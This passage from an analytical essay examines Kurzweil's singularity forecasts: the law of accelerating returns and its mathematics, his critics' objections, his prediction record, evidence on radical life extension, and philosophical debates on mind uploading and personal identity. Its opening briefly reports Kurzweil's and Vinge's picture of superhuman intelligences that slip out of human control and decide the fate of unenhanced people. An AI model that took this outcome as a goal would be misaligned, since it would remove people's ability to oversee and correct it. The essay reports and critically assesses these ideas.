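Kurzweil expected superhuman intelligences to look after people who refuse enhancement and to seem like their "transcendent servants", using only a trivial part of their power. In 1993, Vinge had described much the same arrangement as the best outcome he could imagine for unenhanced people. Kurzweil also wrote that progress would get out of our control and that we would lose the illusion of having a hand "on the plug". His forecast for unenhanced people is therefore a displacement narrative in which they are treated kindly, but that treatment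 depends on what the enhanced minds choose to do.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on the law of accelerating returns. In his account, each technology helps people develop the next, and people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. This added spending makes the growth rate itself rise, which he calls double exponential growth.

Kurzweil partly agreed with the common criticism that nothing grows exponentially for long: he thought it was true of any single method, which he called a paradigm. Progress within a paradigm follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off as the method approaches its limits. Engineers then look for another method, and a new S-curve begins. A series of these curves can sustain growth that no single curve could. Fisher and Severini see this as his main advance on Vinge, who also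 took Moore's law as a template but did not distinguish the path of one technology from the path of technology as a whole.

Kurzweil's best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars, for 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. The growth continued through five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, and Kurzweil expected three-dimensional chips to take over when it ended, by 2019.

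He also gave a simple mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that the power of a computer is proportional to W. If computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then

dW/dt = kW

and knowledge grows exponentially. If N, the amount people spend on computing, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes

dW/dt = kNW

and the growth is double exponential.

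The model assumes that a unit of computing always adds to knowledge at the same rate, however much people already know. Economists have found evidence against this in several fields. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which found that the productivity of research may be halving about every 13 years. Chips kept improving because companies put many more researchers to work on them. Kurzweil can say that his law already includes growing investment, which has so far been enough to sustain progress in computing. But investment in people cannot keep doubling forever, so over the long run his argument requires machines to do the research.

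Kurzweil's argument is weaker when he extends the law beyond computing. He applied it to all technology, then to biological evolution, and in 2005 to the history of the universe, which he divided into six epochs ending with intelligence spreading through all matter and energy. Critics have called this religion. Another problem is that he could measure computing power per dollar for a century, but there is no agreed quantity to plot for most of the universe's 13 billion years.

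### Twenty thousand years in one century

The law's most famous consequence is a comparison. Kurzweil wrote that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) still quotes the figure. It follows from his estimate that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the rate of 2000, and the total is

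10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years

Counting each decade at its starting rate gives multiples of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, for a total of 10,230 years. If the rate rises smoothly, as Kurzweil believed, the total is about 14,800 years. His own figure is higher than both, though the difference matters much less than the claim itself.

Kurzweil used the same rule to make a nearer-term prediction. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed Bill Joy's fears by saying that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they might need a hundred years of work at the current rate, but said that this would take only 25 calendar years. Again he seems to have used the end-of-decade rates, which give 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. If the rate grew smoothly, it would take about 30 years.

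The 25 years have now passed. In the same essay, Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century's progress equalled only about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. By his reckoning, the period from 2001 to 2025 should therefore have brought four times as much technological change as the century that introduced aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and computers. Someone might defend that claim for computing alone, but it is very hard to defend for medicine, transport, energy or housing, and Kurzweil was talking about technology as a whole.

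It is also hard to refute, because he gave no unit of progress. Nobody can count the years of progress between a horse and a car the way they can count the transistors on a chip. *Reinventing humanity*, a later article by Kurzweil, puts the twentieth century at 20 years of progress instead of 25, and the change does not seem to be based on any measurement.

### Does anything become infinite?

In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil also wrote that people would make another 20 years of progress in 14 years, and then the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, continued the series to show that it leads to absurdity. If each step took half as long as the one before, the steps would last 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on, for a total of 28 years, and infinitely many of them would be over by 2028.

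Kurzweil's rule does not imply this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive blocks of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. They keep getting shorter, but not fast enough to finish by any date. If x is the rate of progress, Kurzweil's rule gives exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, which never becomes infinite. Halving each step gives hyperbolic growth, which follows

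dx/dt = kx²

and has the solution x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t), where x₀ is the starting value. Here every doubling takes half as long as the last, and x becomes infinite at t = 1/(kx₀). Double exponential growth is faster than the ordinary kind, but it too is finite at every date.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that many people who predict a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Kurzweil had conceded this in 2001, when he wrote that "the growth rates remain finite" and that a break would appear only to people with our present limitations.

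Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, argued in an essay on his site, The Technium, that an exponential curve looks the same everywhere and so has no special point at which to place a singularity. The position of the curve's "knee", where Kurzweil said growth turns explosive, depends on how someone draws the axes. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted that the growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said the word referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and had nothing to do with infinity. On this account, a period is special because of its effect on people. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million has the same shape on a chart, but it changed how most people in rich countries live.

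This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it makes his claim somewhat less precise. Because he means a period in which life changes beyond recognition, rather than an infinity whose date anyone can calculate from the equation, choosing 2045 requires a further judgement about how much change is enough.

Kurzweil's equations are also in tension with his story about the scientists. Suppose that scientists need two years of their own thinking time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because they now think twice as fast, the third takes six months, and all later doublings fit within four years of the start. This hyperbolic growth would run into a physical limit before it reached infinity, but until then it would be far more abrupt than anything in his charts. The smooth charts and firm dates come from the exponential model, while the most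 dramatic passages come from the hyperbolic one.

### How he reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections, where Moravec had scaled up from the retina. He took 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 connections each, and allowed 200 calculations a second for each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

That is 200 times Moravec's later figure. In Kurzweil's 2001 model, $1,000 would buy this much computing by about 2023. In 2005 he rounded the estimate down to 10¹⁶ and moved the date to around 2020. He then allowed time for neuroscientists to scan the brain and learn how it works, and predicted that in 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by conversing so well that judges took it for a person.

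Kurzweil based the date of 2045 on a projection of computing hardware. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, equal to the capacity of ten billion human brains. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it would add a billion times the capacity of the whole human race every year. He judged this change profound enough to count as the singularity.

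These figures measure calculations, but Kurzweil used them to make claims about intelligence. Walsh notes that claims about exponential growth in intelligence depend entirely on the scale used, because exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Vinge's example of a fast-thinking dog illustrates a similar point, that a billion times the computing power need not produce a mind a billion times better. Kurzweil himself said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, yet he gave his billionfold figure without that caveat.

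The sixteen-year gap between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 is also odd. Kurzweil wrote that once a computer reached human level it would "necessarily soar past it", since it could copy what it learned to other machines and would think and remember faster. Good and Vinge thought such a machine would soon take over the design of its successors, but Kurzweil has computing power continue along much the same curve until 2045. Yudkowsky has criticized people who extend Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and his criticism applies here. If machines speed up the research, the singularity should come before 2045. If they do not, it is unclear why computing power would keep rising along the curve.

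### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's date of 2045 in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, but Allen and Greaves expected it to slow down because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last.

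In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying, since he cited only the 2001 essay. Kurzweil had given his main answer to this kind of objection five years earlier, when he told Kelly that the design of the brain is about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. His reason was that the design is in the genome, which contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of information once its repetitions are compressed, less than many computer programs.

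The figure is a fair reason to think that the brain is not infinitely complicated, but it gives little idea of how long understanding the brain will take. A cell reads the genome using chemistry that the genome does not specify, and an adult brain also contains decades of experience. Even short instructions can be hard to decipher. A protein's sequence may fit on one page, yet biologists spent half a century learning to predict how proteins fold. The neuroscientist David Linden similarly argued that data about the brain may be growing exponentially while insight grows only steadily.

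Allen and Greaves have so far been closer to the truth about the brain. Kurzweil said in May 2006 that researchers would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, and they have not. But this held up AI less than Allen and Greaves's argument implied, because engineers took the third route on the list and built neural networks from scratch, which learned mostly from enormous amounts of text.

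Kurzweil had also described this route in 2001, writing that engineers could train large neural networks to understand language and then have them read all the world's literature. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century. But he called reverse engineering of the brain the "most compelling" scenario and based his timetable on it. He was too confident about neuroscience, but having several routes protected his AI forecast from that error, much as Vinge had hoped his own four routes would.

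### Modis and the milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's charts of long-run progress. In 2002 he published a list of turning points in the history of the universe, which he called canonical milestones. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined the views of thirteen sources, including himself. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades as the list approaches the present.

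Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* with some irritation. He recalled that ten years earlier he had thought he was the first to discover the subject, but then found that a growing "cult" had discovered it too. He complained that Kurzweil and his followers did not define their terms precisely, check their data or estimate their uncertainties.

The choice of milestones can make progress appear to accelerate even if it hasn't. People know more about recent events and divide them more finely, so a list drawn up in 2000 may include both the transistor and the personal computer but only one entry for a hundred million years of fish evolution. Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists from different sources and found the same trend in all of them, so one author's whims can't explain it, but a bias shared by everyone living in the same century could. His charts also measured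 time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, which puts the present infinitely far along the axis, so the line can never reach the future. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it anyway, Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" and said the chart showed only that there had been acceleration.

Andrey Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* uses the same milestones but fits a hyperbolic curve to them. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date and cannot continue past it, so on this reading the trend has to break, and the milestones cannot show what will follow.

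Modis (2011) argued in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. The two curves are almost indistinguishable at first. Modis would place the knee, where growth seems to turn explosive, no later than 13 per cent of the S-curve's ceiling, and the exponential is still only about 15 per cent higher there. Someone who sees growth turn explosive at that point can therefore expect it to level off at less than eight times the current level. Modis gave other arguments against a singularity in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, including that societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with deaths from car accidents.

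Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagreed only about how long the S-curve would take to level off. This is largely right, since Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing but puts that limit a couple of centuries away. Early data cannot settle the disagreement because the curves look alike until they near the ceiling, and Modis had no independent way of finding the ceiling.

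Modis's own record is mixed. Fisher and Severini report that he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent, though he presented this as a rough guide. The figure for the United States is now about 92 per cent. He also estimated that the rate of change in our lives had peaked around 1990. Twenty years after his original article, he claimed in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the milestones supported this estimate. An exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he had seen none. His S-curve put the next at about 2033. But choosing milestones is a matter of judgement, and a historian who wanted to defend the exponential trend could nominate the smartphone, gene editing and the neural networks of the 2010s. Modis's refutation is therefore unconvincing for the same reason as Kurzweil's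 charts.

### Superhuman machines without a runaway

In 2016 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, had no doubt that machines would surpass humans and expected this in 30 or 40 years, but he thought runaway growth improbable. One argument he considered among his strongest was that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. He observed that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech without improving the methods by which they learn; people had slowly improved those methods.

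This is a better argument against Good than against Kurzweil. Good's argument depends on machines that improve themselves, whereas the law of accelerating returns can operate through human engineers using better and better tools, as it did through the twentieth century. Walsh's observation is also about the systems of 2016, and more general ones might behave differently.

Walsh's argument from computational complexity is harder for Kurzweil to answer. If each extra item in a planning problem doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more items in the same time, and one a billion times faster only thirty more. Walsh concedes that such results usually concern the worst case, and that programs often find good answers by shortcuts. Even so, exponential growth in hardware could bring only steady gains on some of the problems people most want to solve, as Vinge had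 suggested in his counterpoint to Moore's law.

Walsh's dates begin only a year after Kurzweil's singularity, and the two disagree mainly about what comes next. Walsh thought people might still have to do much of the programming "painfully ourselves" and that the effects on society might be less dramatic than either optimists or pessimists predicted.

### How his predictions have fared

To his credit, Kurzweil makes more dated predictions than most writers on the singularity. In 2010 he assessed 147 of them in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, mostly forecasts for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two categories as right, he claimed 86 per cent accuracy.

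Others have rated Kurzweil's forecasts lower. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge them. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reported that fewer than half of the ratings were true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, volunteers judged more than half of them false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. Volunteers recruited online are not neutral judges, and many of the statements were vague enough for reasonable people to disagree. But these problems cannot explain a gap as large as that between 86 per cent and less than half, which suggests that Kurzweil decided most doubtful cases in his own favour. The poorer result for 2019 would also be expected if errors in the assumed rate of change build up over time.

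His hardware forecasts were more accurate. He expected a supercomputer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2010, and Sequoia, an American machine, had about that peak speed in 2012. His forecast for personal computers was further off. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, does about 50 trillion operations a second for each $1,000 of its price, 1/400 of what he forecast for 2023. But he was counting simpler operations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper. Adjusted for that difference, the shortfall is about a factor of four.

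IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor, a computing pioneer, that a machine will pass as human by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. Kurzweil wins if the computer fools at least two judges and also ranks level with or above at least two of the people on the judges' scores for humanness.

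Results from shorter tests already favour Kurzweil. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges mistook OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a human persona, for the human 73 per cent of the time. In late 2026, with three years left in the bet, Kurzweil's side no longer looks eccentric. The result does not settle the bet, however, because two hours give an expert far more chances to find a weakness.

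In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that human-level intelligence included creativity, musical and artistic ability, responding properly to emotion and "physically moving through the world". AI systems can write songs, but the household robots that Moravec hoped for are still rare. Kurzweil could win his bet in 2029 with a machine that falls short of this definition, because the machine only has to pass for human in conversation.

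## Uploading and life extension: what was promised and what has been achieved

In his account of the singularity, Kurzweil promised readers that medicine would keep them alive into the 2040s and that uploading would then free their minds from bodies that wear out. Death rates and clinical trials are a fairly direct test of the first promise. The second needs engineering that does not exist yet. It also depends on whether an upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the person whose brain it copied.

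### Three bridges to a longer life

In 2004 Kurzweil and Terry Grossman, a doctor in Colorado, published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which describes three stages of life extension, called "bridges". The first was what people could already do, mainly diet, exercise, medical tests and supplements, of which Kurzweil was then taking about 250 a day. It was meant to keep a middle-aged reader alive until the second, biotechnology, when doctors would control the activity of genes and grow new tissue to replace the old. In the third, robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside.

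The first bridge only has to keep people alive until the next one is available, without curing ageing, so the dates matter a great deal. If the second bridge arrives thirty years late, many of the book's middle-aged readers will have died by then, with only the benefits of a good diet and exercise.

The bridges are meant to lead to longevity escape velocity, an idea that the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised in 2004. Suppose that someone has L expected years left, and that medical progress adds g years to remaining life expectancy for every calendar year. After t years the person has

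L − (1 − g)t

years left. With 20 expected years and a gain of 0.2, the person loses a net 0.8 years each year and runs out after 25. At a gain of 0.5 the 20 years last for 40, and at 0.9 for 200. At a gain of 1 they never run out.

This account simplifies life expectancy, which is an average for a population and not a set number of years that each person has left. Even without medical progress, someone who survives a year loses less than a full year of remaining life expectancy, because the average no longer includes the people who died that year. People would also still die after reaching escape velocity. A person whose risk of dying stayed at 1 per cent a year, roughly the risk of a 65-year-old in a rich country, would have an even chance of dying within 69 years.

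Longevity escape velocity would require death rates to fall much faster than they have so far. Adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age, so to hold an ageing person's risk steady, medicine would have to halve the death rate at each age every eight years, a fall of about 8 per cent a year. Death rates among old people in rich countries have typically fallen by 1 or 2 per cent a year.

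In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. That had not happened by 2011, and in June 2024 he told *The Guardian* that he expected it in the early 2030s. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since made the similarly ambitious forecast that the human lifespan will double.

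### The longest-lived populations

The best evidence against these forecasts comes from the countries where people already live longest. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues (2024) analysed national death statistics from 1990 to 2019 for Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy at birth in rich countries rose by about 30 years over the twentieth century, or 0.3 years per calendar year, and they used that pace as their standard for radical life extension.

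Life expectancy in these places rose by an average of about six and a half years over the 29 years, or 0.22 years per calendar year, and in most of them the rise slowed. This is less than half the rate Kurzweil gave in 2001. People who were already old gained less than this, because part of the rise came from preventing deaths at younger ages.

Life expectancy is rising more slowly because few people now die young, so further gains have to come from extending the lives of the old. Saving a baby from an infection may add eighty years to one life, while saving an 85-year-old from a heart attack may add only five or six, because other diseases are likely to follow soon. Jay Olshansky, who led the study, recalls in TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted in 1990 that the rise would start to slow at the beginning of the twenty-first century.

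Deaths in these populations also became concentrated in a narrower age range, as one would expect if people were approaching a common limit. *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a summary for German sports doctors in sportärztezeitung, gives the study's estimate that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100. William Mair, a biologist who studies ageing, notes in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that average life expectancy rose over the period but maximum lifespan did not. Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 at 122, still holds the record for the longest life.

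Supporters of life extension object that this history comes from medicine that treated the diseases of old age one at a time rather than ageing itself. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that an industry trying to slow and reverse ageing should do much better over several decades, though hardly any of its treatments have reached patients. This objection is sound but limited. Figures that end in 2019 cannot measure the effect of treatments nobody had taken, and Olshansky and colleagues themselves call radical life extension implausible "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed".

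But the objection also takes away one of Kurzweil's arguments, which extrapolated from the rise in life expectancy. If past trends can't predict what anti-ageing medicine will do, they don't support a date in the early 2030s either, and the case for that date has to rest on the treatments.

### What the trials have found

Nobody has yet shown that a treatment for ageing makes people live longer. A trial that measured lifespan directly would take decades, so researchers usually rely on substitute measures. A common one is the epigenetic clock, a formula that estimates biological age from chemical marks on a person's DNA.

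In February 2025 Heike Bischoff-Ferrari and colleagues reported in *Nature Aging* on 777 people aged 70 or over in the DO-HEALTH trial. By some epigenetic clocks, those who took a gram of omega-3 fatty acids a day for three years aged three to four months less than those who did not. In March 2026 researchers on COSMOS, an American trial, reported that taking a multivitamin daily for two years reduced measured ageing by a few months.

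Nobody knows whether lowering a person's age on the clock by a month adds a month of life. Even if it does, the omega-3 result amounts to only about 0.1 years of added life per calendar year. A person may also be able to make this gain only once, whereas escape velocity requires new gains every year on top of the earlier ones.

Rapamycin, which doctors use to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs, lengthens the lives of mice. In the PEARL trial, published in April 2025, healthy adults took a placebo or one of two low weekly doses of the drug for 48 weeks. Rapamycin did not reduce the fat around their internal organs, which was the trial's main measure, though women on the higher dose gained lean tissue. The trial was small and short, so it is better evidence about the drug's safety than about its effect on ageing.

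Results in mice are much larger. In 2025 a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing in Cologne gave mice rapamycin together with trametinib, a cancer drug, and lengthened their median lifespan by about 30 per cent. But laboratory mice often die of cancer, and both drugs hold back tumours. People die of a wider range of causes, so they might gain less.

The treatment closest to Kurzweil's second bridge is partial reprogramming, in which doctors briefly switch on genes that return cells to a younger state. In January 2026 the American company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared it to begin a human trial in patients with damaged optic nerves. Success would matter to those patients and show that the method can work in people, but it would not show that anyone can rejuvenate a whole body, where every vital organ has to stay healthy at once.

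### Moravec's surgeon

Moravec wanted people to move to better hardware because he thought a longer life would not be enough. In an article he adapted from *Mind Children*, he wrote that long life "loses much of its point" if people must spend it listening to superintelligent machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He doubted that genetic engineering would help enough, because improved humans would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures, and would still think with neurons, which switch less than a thousand times a second.

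In *Mind Children* he described an operation that would do this. An essay on uploading in The Anarchist Library summarises the steps:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and rests its hand on the brain. Instruments in the hand map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons.
2. A computer uses the recordings to build a program that simulates this layer.
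3. The surgeon gives the patient a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes replace the layer's signals with those of the program. The patient tries this until satisfied that it makes no difference.
4. The surgeon leaves the program switched on. The old tissue still receives signals, but the rest of the brain ignores its output, and tiny instruments cut it away.
5. The hand sinks a little deeper and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty.
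6. The surgeon lifts out its hand, and the body dies.

By then, in Moravec's account, the patient has stayed conscious while their mind moved to the computer. The New York Review of Books quotes his ending, in which the patient wakes in a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice". In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, an essay on Leadership University's website, Moravec called such procedures "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

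The button cannot give the patient the reassurance it is meant to provide. The Anarchist Library essay points out that feeling no change during the operation would prove nothing. If the program sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals the old layer would have sent, the patient will report no difference, whether he is moving into the machine or gradually dying.

### Would an upload be conscious?

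The philosopher John Searle thought that Kurzweil had missed this problem. Reviewing *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, he accepted all its forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, but thought them irrelevant. He argued that brains cause consciousness through particular biological processes, and that a computer that models those processes only simulates them. He saw no more reason to think that a perfect simulation of a brain would be conscious than that a perfect simulation of a stomach could digest a pizza.

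Searle's best-known argument for this is the Chinese Room, which he introduced in 1980 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Chinese Room Argument*). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to pass back. His answers convince them that he understands Chinese, though he does not understand a word. Like the man, a computer only follows rules for manipulating symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

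Kurzweil replied in The New York Review of Books the following month. He argued that the man in the room is only the central processor of a much larger system, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. In the same way, he wrote, he understood English although none of his neurons did. He answered the pizza example by saying that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest one. He proposed to build a "functionally equivalent re-creation" of the brain, and pointed out that implants were already performing the functions of damaged tissue in people with deafness or Parkinson's disease.

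Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, estimated that the man in Searle's Chinese room would need perhaps 50,000 years of work to produce one second of intelligent conversation. Moravec thought the understanding would lie in the changing pattern of symbols in the mountain of paper this work would produce. This makes it less surprising that the man understands nothing, since he is a very small part of a very large process.

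Searle answered that the phrase "functionally equivalent" obscures the question of whether such a system would be conscious. A pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to a person at producing the answers to sums, but it has none of the thoughts a person has while working them out. He had no objection in principle to an artificial brain made of something other than neurons, as long as it had the same power to cause consciousness. But then the hardware would matter, contrary to Kurzweil's claim that "We will be software, not hardware."

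Searle was right that Kurzweil's example of an artificial stomach does not support Kurzweil's argument. The stomach digests pizza because it contains acid and enzymes, or substitutes for them, and a program does not. But the comparison assumes that consciousness, like digestion, cannot be produced by a program alone. Chalmers notes in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an extract from a 2010 paper, that some properties survive simulation and others do not. For example, a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. The dispute is therefore about whether consciousness survives simulation.

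David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher of mind, argues that a complete upload would be conscious. He uses the thought experiment Moravec proposed at school, in which artificial parts that work exactly like the originals gradually replace a brain. Consciousness might vanish suddenly, but then replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, would have to take someone from full consciousness to none. It might fade, but then there would be people who had lost half their experience, perhaps seeing only in black and white, yet behaved normally and sincerely believed that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds the third possibility, that consciousness stays, by far the most plausible.

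Searle had imagined something like the second possibility in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. The patient feels his consciousness shrinking and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that all is well. It is hard to see what could notice the change, because by assumption every remaining part of the brain receives the same signals and behaves the same way as before, so nothing in the brain would correspond to the patient's alarm. The patient would have to be unaware that he was fading. This is strange, but that does not make it impossible, and Chalmers admits that no theory of consciousness has general support.

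The argument also assumes that computerized replacements can perfectly reproduce whatever the parts of a brain do. Chalmers says his conclusion would not apply if some of what those parts do cannot be computed. An approximate copy might behave well enough to satisfy the patient's family and still lack something important.

### Would it be the same person?

Even if an upload is conscious, it could be someone other than the original person. Chalmers gives the example of a twin identical to him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would not survive as the twin.

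Moravec's answer was pattern identity, the idea that a person is a pattern and not the material that carries it. He argued that people remain the same even though their bodies constantly replace their material through eating, excreting and growing new cells, so the material cannot be what makes them who they are. He also compared a person to a message. He typed "I am not jelly", and the sentence passed through a keyboard and many circuits into thousands of printed books. He claimed that it was still only one message, and that he too was a single pattern that could be carried and copied in this way.

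The Anarchist Library essay objects to both arguments. The body's pattern changes over a lifetime, as its material does, and a person who loses a thousand neurons is still the same person. If change shows that the material does not matter, it should show the same about the pattern. A defender can appeal to continuity, as with Vinge's growing mind, but an instant copy may not have it. The comparison of a person to a message is weaker still. Burning one copy of a book does not destroy its message, but a person with a living duplicate would still care which of them was burned.

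Chalmers illustrates this difficulty with a man called Dave. A machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and creates an upload, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, lives on. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave and should keep Dave's house and friends, and that DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it is unclear why destroying BioDave's brain should turn DigiDave into Dave.

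One possible reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely connected to him, so DigiDave, the upload, is Dave only if BioDave, the biological original, is gone. That makes a person's survival depend on someone else's fate. Chalmers prefers a reply that draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit. Dave survives as both, even though he cannot be identical to both, and survival is what he should care about. This leaves the practical problem of who would own Dave's property. Searle had asked Kurzweil a similar question about who would vote and who would be married to Kurzweil's wife if he made a million copies of himself.

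Gradual replacement, the method of Moravec's surgeon, avoids most of this because there is never a second Dave. Chalmers imagines replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job. After one month, he is surely still Dave. If he remains the same person from each month to the next, then he is still Dave after a hundred months, when no biological brain is left. Anyone who denies this has to identify the month in which he died or say that he died gradually. But the brain also replaces its matter naturally, so saying that Dave died gradually seems to imply that everyone does in the course of ordinary life.

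The argument has the same form as the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet after enough removals there is no heap. So the argument from small steps cannot prove by itself that the end is like the beginning. Chalmers adds a better reason to think Dave survives. If Dave stays awake throughout, he has a single unbroken stream of consciousness, and it is hard to say what more survival could require.

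Chalmers then imagines the replacement taking hours, minutes or seconds instead of years. If Dave survives a replacement that takes a few seconds, it seems he should also survive one that happens all at once. Chalmers thinks the best pessimistic reply is that survival depends on the intermediate stages, just as a ship remains the same ship if its owners replace it plank by plank, but an exact duplicate built elsewhere is a different ship. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to undergo a procedure that scanned and destroyed his brain all at once.

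Kurzweil had noticed the same difficulty. In his 2001 essay, he accepted that if someone copied him while he slept, he would not let them dispose of the original. But he also thought he would survive gradual replacement, even though it could end with exactly the same machine as the copying, and he treated this as a real paradox.

Kurzweil's promise of immortality depends on instant copying, the more doubtful kind of uploading. The New York Review of Books quotes him as writing that immortality would be "a matter of being sufficiently careful to make frequent backups". A backup loaded after an accident is an instant copy, with no stages in between. Gradual uploading may move a person safely out of an ageing body, but it would still leave them with a single existence that a fire could end.

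Kurzweil also hopes to bring back his father, who died in 1970, using the letters, music and other papers he left. This would require an even more doubtful kind of uploading, in which a person is reconstructed from records. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person if the records were good. An optimist would say that a reconstructed Einstein had woken from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that he was at best a copy.

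Chalmers also asks whether an upload could keep improving itself and remain the same person. He thinks it could, provided each stage is psychologically continuous with the last. Vinge was less sure, because he feared that a mind that grew without limit would leave its original self behind.

Philosophers have not generally moved towards Kurzweil's view. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. About 38 per cent leaned towards calling this survival and 31 per cent towards calling it death. When he and David Bourget asked about uploading itself in a 2020 survey, about 27 per cent chose survival and 54 per cent chose death. A vote does not settle the question, but anyone who tells the public that uploading is a way to survive should mention that most philosophers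 who take a side disagree.

### How much of a brain has anyone copied?

To upload someone, engineers would need a detailed map of that person's brain and a working simulation built from the map. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Researchers have so far worked with much smaller numbers:

| Work | Neurons | Fraction of the human number |
|---|---|---|
| Map of a roundworm's nervous system, 1986 | 302 | 1 in 285 million |
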